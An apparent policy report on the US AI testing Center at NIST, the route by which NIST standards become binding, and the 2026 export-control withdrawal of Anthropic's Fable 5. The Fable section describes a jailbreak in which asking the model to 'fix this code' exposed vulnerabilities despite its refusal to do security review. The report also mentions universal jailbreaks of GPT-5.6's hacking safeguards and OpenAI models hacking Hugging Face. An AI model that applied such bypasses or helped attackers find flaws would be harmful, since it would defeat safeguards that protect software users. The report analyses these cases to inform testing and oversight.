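Representative Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would let the Center's director send assessments straight to the National Security Council while the Center remained under NIST. The president's advisers would hear about a dangerous model early but would have no special authority over what the Center wrote about it. They could still pressure the commerce secretary, but that would take an extra step and involve more people who might object.

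Moving staff to the White House may also make it harder for outsiders to obtain their work. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration then declined to produce the key documents. The refusal came in a letter from Cairncross's office.

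### Which safeguards would have helped

Transformer argues that writing the Center into law would help insulate it from political influence. A law like Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would make the Center harder to abolish, but nobody abolished it in 2026, and such a law would have done little about what did happen that year.

| Event in 2026 | A law like H.R. 9363 | A fixed term, with dismissal only for good cause | A duty to publish results |
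|---|---|---|---|
| Burns replaced (April) | No help | Only if he had formally started | No help |
| Agreements taken offline (May) | No help | No help | Only if it also covered agreements |
| Reports halted (June) | No help, since publishing would be optional | Some help, if the director was willing to refuse | Would have prevented most of it |
| Fall's departure (July) | No help | Only if someone forced him out | No help |
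| Officials reporting to the White House (autumn) | Would give the director another route to the White House | Little help | Would make findings harder to bury |

The bill would not protect the director against dismissal, so a commerce secretary could replace the next Burns just as easily.

A fixed term does little to protect an agency's director unless the law also limits the reasons for dismissal. FBI directors have ten-year terms, but Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. Even if the law required a good reason, a secretary could try to supply one. Weeks would have said that Astin lacked objectivity, and Astin would have had to persuade a court that a scientific disagreement was not misconduct. The government might also challenge the limit as an intrusion on the president's power over the executive branch, though Congress has traditionally had more freedom to protect officials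 whom a department head appoints.

Protecting the director would not protect the rest of the Center's staff. Most of them have ordinary civil service protection at best, and the experts it would hire under the bill's special pay rules might have less. Even if nobody fires her, a specialist who could double her salary at an AI company will leave if she spends six months on an evaluation that nobody is allowed to read.

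A duty to publish would have made the most difference. Congress set a deadline for building investigations, and it could likewise have required the Center to publish, within 90 days of a model's release, a summary of what it tested, what access it had and what it found. Instead of a phone call in June, Cairncross would then have needed an act of Congress to stop the reports, or a legal reason to withhold each one.

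Classification is the obvious loophole, because some results should stay secret, such as a working method for attacking a power grid, and an administration that wanted to suppress a report could use that exception to withhold all of it. Congress could narrow the loophole by requiring a short unclassified statement for every model, even if it gave only the test date and the reason for withholding the rest. Readers would then know that a report existed and could ask for it.

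A duty to publish would also give developers a reason to decline testing, and the Center could lose access to the models it most needs to test. Publishing some weeks after release would reduce this problem by giving developers time to fix the flaws before the report appears.

Regulators face these pressures too, and presidents also replace their leaders. But a regulator that drops a rule usually has to give reasons, which a company or a public interest group can challenge in court. Since NIST has no general duty to publish, nobody had an obvious reason to sue when the Center stopped publishing about American models.

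## How cybersecurity standards went from voluntary to binding

A developer can ignore the Center's findings even when the Center publishes them. NIST's cybersecurity advice was also voluntary at first, but New York banks and companies that make aircraft parts for the Pentagon now have to follow versions of it. Other authorities made those versions binding by attaching consequences to NIST's documents, without giving NIST any new power over these businesses.

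A voluntary standard can gain force in four ways. A government can refuse to buy from companies that don't follow it. A regulator or a state can copy it into a binding rule. A court or an agency can treat a company more leniently for having followed it. Customers, insurers and business partners can also come to expect companies to follow it, even if no law requires it.

### The Cybersecurity Framework

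In 2012 the Senate failed to pass a bill on the security of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure. Business groups had objected that even voluntary standards would turn into regulation. On February 12, 2013, President Obama issued an executive order that gave NIST a year to write a voluntary framework with industry. NIST's staff asked for comments, held five workshops and circulated a draft that October. They published the Cybersecurity Framework on February 12, 2014.

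The business groups' worry was reasonable, because the same order required agencies that already regulated infrastructure to compare their rules with NIST's draft and propose changes if the rules were inadequate.

The Framework sorts security work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each contains a list of outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of computers, with references to more detailed standards. A company writes down which outcomes it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then plans how to close the gap. A small water utility might start with the inventory and leave round-the-clock monitoring for later. The Framework has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify anyone's use of it. Two companies with very different security can both truthfully say they use it, which made it easy for industry to accept.

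In May 2017 President Trump ordered every federal agency to manage its cyber risks with NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Version 2.0, published in February 2024, is meant for organizations of every kind and adds a sixth function, "govern", which covers who in an organization is responsible for security decisions.

Other authorities gave the Framework legal weight outside the federal government. In 2017 New York's financial regulator issued a cybersecurity rule whose list of core functions closely follows NIST's five. The regulator can fine banks and insurers that break the rule. The no-regulatory-use clause doesn't stop regulators from copying what NIST publishes. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued by its customers over a data breach has a defense if its security program reasonably conformed to the Framework or another recognized standard. In 2021 Congress required the federal health department,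 when setting a fine for a hospital or insurer, to consider whether the organization had followed such practices for the previous year.

It is much less clear how many companies use the Framework or whether it has made them safer. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the agencies responsible for sixteen infrastructure sectors had determined the extent of adoption in only three. They had taken first steps in four others and had not started in the remaining nine. The best evidence of improvement came from 146 water utilities that had asked for government help. Their use of recommended security measures rose by about 32%, but utilities that ask for help are probably keener than most to improve, and the figure doesn't measure whether they had fewer break-ins.

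The Center could have the same problem with its guidance on testing. Even if every large developer announced that it followed the guidance, the government would not know whether the tests had improved.

### How a NIST recommendation became a contract term

NIST went further in 2015 with a more detailed document, Special Publication 800-171, which lists security requirements for companies that hold controlled unclassified information. This information is sensitive but not secret, such as the drawings for a fighter jet part. One requirement is multifactor authentication for administrators, and for other users when they connect over a network. To log in, they need a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a separate device.

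NIST could only recommend this, but the Pentagon made it binding through a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, which requires contractors that hold this information to follow NIST's publication. According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the Pentagon has required contractors to meet 110 such security requirements since 2016. A company that signed a contract to supply aircraft parts was therefore as obligated to use multifactor authentication as it was to deliver the parts. A company that disliked the requirement could decline the contract.

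For several years, contractors judged their own compliance and hardly anyone checked it. When auditors visited some of them, they found that signing the clause had not ensured compliance. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out for reasons such as contracts that had expired or did not involve controlled unclassified information. Auditors examined the remaining nine and found deficiencies in multifactor authentication, passwords, the repair of known vulnerabilities and the protection of data on removable drives.

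Nine companies are too few to estimate how common the failures were, and the auditors had not chosen the original 26 at random. The audit's findings about the Pentagon are stronger evidence. Its contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met NIST's requirements, and they didn't always know which contractors held sensitive information. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents. Inside Defense reported that another audit found companies doing military research were also failing to protect sensitive information.

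The 2019 audit also led to an argument about whether a standard can become a maximum. The auditors wanted contractors to use passwords of at least fifteen characters and to lock idle accounts after fifteen minutes. The Pentagon's technology office replied that federal rules on this category of information did not allow it to demand so much, but the auditors disagreed. If the office had been right, NIST's list would have limited what a customer could ask of its own suppliers. Anyone who makes an AI model test binding should decide beforehand whether buyers may demand more than the test requires.

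From November 30, 2020, contractors whose contracts included the clause had to assess themselves against NIST's list and enter the results in a government database, according to PubKGroup. A company starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. It loses five points if it has no multifactor authentication, or three if it uses it only for administrators and remote users.

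A score is easier to check than a general promise, but a company can still report a false one. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, reported 104 points in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired put the correct score at −142. The company did not correct the database until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in a settlement that the Justice Department announced in March 2025. The government could punish the company because it had made a claim to get paid. But the false score had stood for more than two years before it was corrected, and a settlement does not recover data that an intruder may have copied.

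### Outside certification

The Pentagon responded in 2019 by announcing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program meant to move away from what the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) calls a "self-attestation" model of security. CMMC mostly adds a way to check that contractors meet requirements they had already agreed to.

The checks depend on how sensitive the information is. Companies with only basic contract information assess themselves each year against 15 simple requirements. Companies with controlled unclassified information must meet all 110 requirements and, if the information relates to defense, pass an assessment by an accredited private firm every three years. Contractors with the most critical information must meet another 24 requirements, and the Pentagon's own assessors check that they do.

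CMMC also gave NIST's list a pass mark. A company with at least 88 of the 110 points can get a conditional certificate and has 180 days to fix the rest. It can postpone only minor items and some encryption problems, so a company without multifactor authentication fails regardless of its total score.

Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the defense industry, complained about the cost and complexity of the program's first version. The Pentagon simplified the program in 2021, issued the final rule in 2024 and began putting it into contracts on November 10, 2025, ten years after NIST published the underlying list. Outside assessments were to become a general requirement a year later.

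There were not enough assessors. By December 2025 the program had 92 authorized assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. The Pentagon expected about 77,000 companies to need an outside certificate eventually. With each certificate lasting three years, every firm would have had to complete

77,000 / (3 × 92) ≈ 280 assessments a year,

or more than one every working day. More firms were waiting for approval, but GAO reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not documented how it would cope with a shortage. Officials could grant waivers, which would have defeated the purpose of the program if they had granted many.

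### The suspension of CMMC

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside certification requirement four months before it was due to begin. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. The Small Business Administration had estimated that certification could cost a small firm up to $593,800, according to Troutman (2026), a law firm. The Pentagon had estimated that an assessment would cost from about $4,000 to $118,000, so the two agencies probably counted different costs.

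The contract clause, the self-assessments and the 110 requirements, including multifactor authentication, all remain in force. The Pentagon checks some companies itself, but most contractors are again the only judges of their own compliance, an arrangement that had failed by 2019.

A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms. It asked companies about self-attestation and other ways to simplify compliance, MeriTalk reported. By September 9 the Pentagon was reviewing more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), which summarizes Harper's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, and many had to pay for a certificate. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wanted the program to rely less on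 assessments that describe a company on a single day. In late October the task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The Cyber AB, the private body that accredits the assessors, defended the program and called its industry-led approach "the converse of bureaucracy". It has an interest in keeping the program, but the evidence from before CMMC supports its view that someone needs to check compliance.

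Some contractors may keep seeking certification because the market expects it, even though the Pentagon has suspended the requirement. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that most contractors in a Redspin survey already had the outside certificate or were still working towards it. Redspin sells these assessments, so its respondents may be unusually committed. But suppliers have reasons to continue, since the requirement may return and a large contractor may prefer a supplier with a certificate.

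### Encryption products

NIST has a smoother record with encryption. In 1994 it issued Federal Information Processing Standard 140, or FIPS 140, which sets requirements for the hardware or software that does a product's encryption. The following year, NIST and the Canadian government set up a program to validate products against the standard. A company that wants to sell to the government hires an accredited private laboratory to test the product and write a report, which officials from the two governments review before issuing a certificate.

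Federal agencies must use validated products when they encrypt sensitive unclassified information. NIST treats data encrypted with an unvalidated product as if it were plain text. The product may be strong, but without validation the agency using it has no accepted evidence that it works. NIST's requirements for defense contractors also call for validated encryption, so contractors who must meet those requirements must also follow NIST's encryption standard.

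A certificate covers a particular version of a product. If the company repairs a security hole, the repaired version may have to be validated again. Until it is, an agency may have to choose between a validated product with a known hole and a safer one without a certificate. Validations also take a long time. NIST set September 21, 2026, as the date for moving certificates under the previous edition of the standard to a historical list, seven years after the current edition took effect.

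Compulsory standards can also spread mistakes, as federal certification did with the NSA's suspicious constants for Dual_EC.

### Gas pumps

The oldest and most successful example is NIST's Handbook 44, which contains the technical requirements for commercial scales, gas pumps and other measuring devices. State and local officials vote on changes each year at the National Conference on Weights and Measures, where manufacturers can argue their case. Every state has adopted the handbook in some form. Some adopt each new edition automatically, and others choose a particular edition.

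To check a gas pump, an inspector pumps gas into a metal can of precisely known volume until the display shows five gallons (1,155 cubic inches). A new pump may be off by up to 3 cubic inches, and a pump already in use by up to 6, or about 0.5%. If a pump in use delivers 7 cubic inches too little, the inspector can take it out of service.

NIST supplies the measurements, the states' officials agree on the allowed error, inspectors do the tests, and state law provides the penalty, so NIST doesn't need to be a regulator. Station owners know the limit in advance and can do the same test themselves with a similar can.

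### State AI laws

Several states have already written NIST's documents or "national standards" into AI laws. They usually name the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023. Like the Cybersecurity Framework, it has no pass mark. A 2024 supplement covers generative AI, such as language models.

Texas gives companies legal credit for following guidance such as NIST's. Its AI law, in force since January 1, 2026, bans AI systems intended for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging people to hurt themselves. A company has a defense if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI supplement or a similar framework. The supplement is a list of suggestions, and the law doesn't define substantial compliance with it, so lawyers would have to argue over what qualifies.

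Because the Texas law refers to the most recent version, a revision by NIST can change a company's defense under that law. Political pressure on NIST therefore has a wider effect. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from the Risk Management Framework. A state can avoid this problem by naming a fixed edition, but that edition may become outdated.

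Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, gave similar credit to companies that followed the Risk Management Framework and corrected their own violations. It covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not dangerous capabilities. In 2025 legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026.

California's law, SB 53, is the most relevant to frontier models. Since January 1, 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

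If NIST finished the Center's draft on uplift experiments and published it as a standard, the Center would gain some leverage without a new federal law. A developer in California could still choose not to run the experiments, but it would have to explain publicly how it deals with national standards, and a customer or reporter could ask why it had left this one out. If the developer's plan promised to follow NIST's method and the developer didn't, the state could sue.

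SB 53 also lets California officials allow developers to follow a federal law, rule or guidance document instead of the state's requirements for reporting serious incidents, if they find the federal requirements at least roughly as strict. Work by NIST and the NSA on AI incidents might eventually contribute to such a document.

Congress could override these state laws. Supporters of a federal ban on state AI rules tried to add one to the annual defense bill at the end of 2025, but the final version didn't include it, MeriTalk reported. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them.

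### Federal purchases of AI

The federal government already attaches conditions when it buys AI, but none of the main ones requires a test by the Center. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office issued contract terms in December and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors mainly support their claims of compliance with documents such as model descriptions and usage policies. There is no standard test of neutrality with a passing score, so for now the process is close to self-attestation.

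The defense law for 2026 is closer to the CMMC approach. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) explains that Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, drawing on standards such as NIST's 800 series, and then to add the framework to its contracts and CMMC. The framework covers model weights, source code and training data, and is meant to be strictest for highly capable systems. Congress set no deadline for finishing it but asked for a progress report by June 16, 2026. Four weeks after that date, the Pentagon suspended much of CMMC, which was supposed to help enforce the framework.

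Section 1513 is meant to protect AI from theft and sabotage. A company could comply fully even if its model gave accurate advice on making nerve agents. To cover that risk, an agency would need a different contract term, perhaps one requiring the Center to have tested the exact model on offer and the vendor to have fixed any serious flaws the Center found.

Such a contract term would have real but limited force. A developer can walk away from the contract, as Anthropic showed when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. A developer can also sell the government a carefully tested version and everyone else a different one. And the government would need a certified competitor to buy from. If only two companies make models good enough for a job and neither is certified, officials will be tempted to grant a waiver.

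### What a binding test of frontier models would need

The standards that became easiest to enforce had something definite to check, an agreed result and somebody to do the checking:

| Standard | What gets checked | Pass mark | Who checks | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook 44 | Each pump or scale | Within a fixed error | State and local inspectors | The device goes out of service |
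| FIPS 140 | One version of an encryption product | Every requirement for its security level | Private laboratories, then two governments | Agencies can't rely on it |
| SP 800-171 | A contractor's computer systems | 110 points, or 88 for now under CMMC | Mostly the contractor, since July 2026 | Possible loss of contracts |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Whatever the organization chooses | None | Nobody, unless another rule requires it | None by itself |
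| The Center's tests | One version of a model | None | The Center | None by itself |

The Center's tests would be easier to make binding than the Cybersecurity Framework in one respect, since they produce scores. A pass mark would be easiest to agree on for safeguards, because almost everyone would accept that a public model should refuse to help make a nerve agent. People disagree about how good at hacking a model should be allowed to be, because the same skill helps defenders.

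Even for safeguards, the Center would need larger tests. In its assessment of GLM-5.2 it used 30 malicious hacking requests. Imagine a rule that a model may comply with at most 1% of such requests. A model that complies with 5% would still get through 30 randomly chosen requests without a single failure

0.95^30 ≈ 21%

of the time. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 requests with no failures, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. The requests would also have to resemble what real criminals ask, which is harder to arrange than the number.

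Keeping the test stable is also difficult, because the Center would have to keep its questions secret and replace those that every good model can answer. Handbook 44 is fair partly because a station owner can run the inspector's test first. The Center can't offer that, but it could publish the method, the scoring and some old questions, as many school examination boards do. The difficulty ratings it already calculates when it compares models would help it replace questions without accidentally making the test harder or easier to pass.

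Patching would cause more trouble for certified AI models than it does for certified encryption products, because developers change their models' instructions and safeguards so often. If every change voided the certificate, it would soon lapse, and a developer might delay an urgent repair to keep it. But if the certificate survived every change, it would soon describe a version of the model that was no longer in use. A workable rule might let developers make repairs immediately but require a short retest within a few weeks, and a full retest when they train the model further or give it powerful new tools.

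Finding enough certifiers should be easier than it was for CMMC. If eight developers each released five frontier models a year, certifiers would have 40 models to test, compared with tens of thousands of companies under CMMC. But they would need rare skills, secure computers and sometimes security clearances, and the few qualified organizations often have ties to the industry. Under FIPS 140, the company also pays its own laboratory, but officials read the laboratory's report before they grant the certificate. The Center could review private testers' reports on AI models in the same way, which would make better use of a small staff than running every test itself.

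This process can take less than ten years. The encryption program was running about a year and a half after NIST issued its standard, because NIST wrote the standard with product testing in mind. The Center could run a proposed test for a year without consequences, publish the errors developers find in it, and only then invite states or purchasing officials to rely on it.

Once purchasing rules or state laws relied on the Center's results, developers would have more to lose from those results and more reason to be careful about what they showed the Center. Developers now choose which version of a model the Center gets, whereas a gas station can't choose which pump the inspector tests. Any such rule or law would therefore also have to specify the version and the access that testers must have.

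## Who can delay or stop a model's release

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a power over exports that NIST has no part in to get two of the world's most capable AI models off the market in under five hours. By contrast, NIST documents gain force through purchasing rules and state laws, which usually takes years.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released the two models, which were versions of the same system, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to find holes in their own software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute and private testers had joined its staff in attacking Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours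 in total before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

Officials already distrusted Anthropic for reasons beyond its dispute with the Pentagon. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organizations to use the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

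Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around part of Fable's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read their paper, described the method in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers gave several models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security issues but repaired it when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the repairs into test scripts through several manual steps. An attacker could compare such a repair with the original code to locate the flaw.

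Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on June 11, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. He added that the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models worried him. (The Financial Times dated his talks with officials to June 12 and reported that he had raised only the broader concern.)

On June 12 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same thing. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a license before any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick this meant the model couldn't be out, Lutnick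 replied, "That's the point." Officials later told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to work with them and had used export controls as a last resort, Fortune (2026) reported.

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but two days later the talks were at an impasse. On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that he did not mention Fable. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

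By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), but it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

### The is-informed letter

Most export controls are published rules that require any company to get a license before it sends a listed item to certain places. The Commerce Department can also send an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a license for something the published rules would let it export without one. The department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

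Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under that law lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named this risk in his letter, according to a Reuters report published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

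Both grounds are a poor fit. A person who types a question into Fable gets an answer, but the model stays on a server. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that using software remotely in this way was not an export. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have it. The military intelligence rule also concerns named countries, but Lutnick applied it everywhere. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so a Canadian at a law firm in Ohio could not use Fable without a license. The British testers who had helped check its safeguards also needed a license to use it.

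Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but Anthropic obeyed it. The 2018 law exempts most export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, and a lawsuit would have made a quick settlement less likely. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the department lifted the order within weeks, which probably left the court with little to decide.

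Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of new models.

### What the Center did

The Center has published nothing about its part in these events. On the night of June 12, Anthropic said that the US government had helped test Fable before launch, but did not name an agency. Transformer reported that the Center had apparently tested the model by then, and that Fall, its director at the time, later held technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials. On June 30, Anthropic said that the Center's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

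Anthropic was describing a result favorable to itself, so its account deserves some caution. It also did not say when the Center tested the old safeguards. If the tests came before June 12, the department's specialists may have had a favorable view of the safeguards when Lutnick acted. If they came afterward, he banned the model before his specialists had checked the disputed safeguards. Neither sequence suggests that the Center's work led to the order.

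It may have had more influence on the decision to lift the restrictions. Lutnick wrote in his June 26 letter that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", and he needed some technical basis for that. But Transformer reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were also pressing the Commerce Department to reopen access, so outsiders can't tell how much the tests influenced the decision.

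A testing office could have helped settle the dispute. Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one working attack in Amazon's paper. This is good evidence that Amazon had obtained nothing dangerous, but the same trick might still get something dangerous from Fable on harder code. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* argued that if people could easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the model could pose the kind of risk that justifies government intervention in other technologies.

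Mowshowitz thought the government's case was nonsense, but he proposed a fair way to test it. Testers would pick real software with an unpatched vulnerability that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Some would attack it through Fable with the "fix this code" trick, and others would use GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. If the Fable group did no better, the jailbreak gave attackers no useful advantage. The Center might have managed a rough version of this small uplift experiment in a few days, but officials had allowed only 90 minutes.

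Officials also had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. After the episode, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could find it.

Amazon's jailbreak would score high on the last point, since programmers routinely ask models to fix code, but low on the first. Writing such a scale is ordinary standards work. If NIST had published one in May, Lutnick could still have ignored it, but Anthropic and Congress would have had a published standard to hold him to.

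### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model was nearly ready when Fable went offline. According to Gizmodo, the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios at the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model's release. OpenAI planned a staggered launch, but Lutnick called its chief executive, Sam Altman, and advised him against even a staggered launch until other agencies had agreed.

On June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Quartz (2026) reported 20 partners and quoted an Altman memo telling employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) called the arrangement a short-term step and said it shouldn't become the default.

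The Center had a clearer role this time. Its staff did the additional testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released the models publicly on July 9, thirteen days after the preview. Nextgov could not establish whether OpenAI had changed them in the meantime (*OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released*, 2026).

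A White House official denied that the government had cleared the release, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best models in one evening, so it had reason to do what the government wanted without being ordered to.

The outcomes are hard to reconcile with the evidence about the two companies' safeguards. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable. The British institute found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6's hacking safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI worked to block each one before launch, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

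Two differences might justify treating Fable more strictly. The British testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, which a real attacker couldn't do, so their success overstates how easy an attack would be. Fable also shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at hacking than any other model, so a small failure in its safeguards might matter more. The administration had not given any such reasons by August 3, when five Democratic senators asked how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they also asked what the Center, NIST and the NSA each do in these decisions, and how a company can rebut the evidence or appeal.

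The senators also worried about the harm unpredictability could do. Customers who can lose access to a model overnight may choose a Chinese one that they can run themselves. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to investigate with a Chinese model because American models' refusals hindered its work.

### Flammable carpets and brake fluid

The agency's tests have supported binding rules before. In 1967 Congress strengthened the Flammable Fabrics Act and let the commerce secretary set flammability standards. The National Bureau of Standards did the research and developed test methods, the secretary issued the standards, and the Federal Trade Commission enforced them.

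In the carpet test, a tester lays a metal plate with an eight-inch hole on a piece of carpet and lights a small tablet in the middle of the hole, which burns about like a dropped match. The piece passes if the charring stops at least an inch from the edge of the hole, and seven of eight pieces have to pass. A carpet maker could read the rule before it took effect and run the test in its own factory.

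The Bureau did similar work on brake fluid, seat belts and tires. In 1966 Congress told the Commerce Department to write the first general safety standards for new cars. That job moved to the new Department of Transportation in 1967 and now belongs to the highway safety agency. Power over fabrics went to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which opened in 1973. A national commission had recommended an independent regulator because existing laws dealt with one hazard at a time and left many products uncovered.

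For a few years, the commerce secretary based binding rules on the Bureau's tests, as Lutnick might with the Center's. The Bureau's scientists supplied the test method, and the secretary had to defend the rule. The arrangement worked tolerably well because the rules were public and applied to every manufacturer.

The flammability standard for children's pajamas also showed why somebody has to look beyond the test. Many manufacturers met the standard by treating the cloth with a chemical called Tris. The test was a sound measure of whether the pajamas would burn, but it didn't check whether the chemical was safe. In 1977 the new Consumer Product Safety Commission banned Tris in children's clothing because it appeared to cause cancer.

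### Should the testers decide?

Because the Center and the export control office answer to the same secretary, the Fable episode weakens the usual argument for separating testers from enforcers, which is that companies will be more open with the testers.

Yet the government also gained more access through the punishment. In the settlement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for their research. A developer under threat may hand over more models, but it may also become careful about what its engineers write down, and nobody outside the company would notice what was missing.

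A better reason to separate testing from release decisions is that testers would otherwise have to investigate their own decisions. If the Center approved a model that later helped somebody black out a city, its staff would have a motive not to look too hard at what they had missed. Congress took the National Transportation Safety Board out of the Transportation Department in 1975 largely for this reason, since an honest report on a plane crash may have to criticize the department's own regulators. A tester whose job is to find danger would also probably always favor tighter restrictions, even ones that, like Anthropic's stricter classifier, made the model more annoying to use.

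But separating testing from the authority to stop a release makes it easy for officials to ignore the testers, which seems to be what happened on June 12. A regulator that did its own testing would at least have had to explain how the evidence led to the ban. Neither Lutnick nor the Center has published a technical explanation.

Transport law offers a partial remedy. The Transportation Department must answer the Safety Board's recommendations in writing within 90 days, and it can refuse them if it gives its reasons. Congress could set up a similar process with a much shorter deadline. It might allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model for ten days in an emergency while the Center tested it. To extend the suspension against the Center's finding, the secretary would have to give written reasons, with a classified annex if necessary. This process would be as fast as the June order, and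 it would have forced somebody to run the experiment.

### The bills

Anthropic accepted government power over releases in principle. On June 10, Amodei called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In its statement two days later, the company said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. The disagreement is about who would run that process and what they would have to prove.

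The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, relies on private auditors. As Transformer describes it, the Center would leave NIST but stay in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee the auditors. A frontier developer would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its recommendations. Most Democrats disliked the draft's limits on state AI laws, and that all but ended its chances of passing in this Congress.

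Three later proposals go further. Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Anthropic circulated its own bill privately until Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

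| Proposal | Who tests | How the government could stop a model | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
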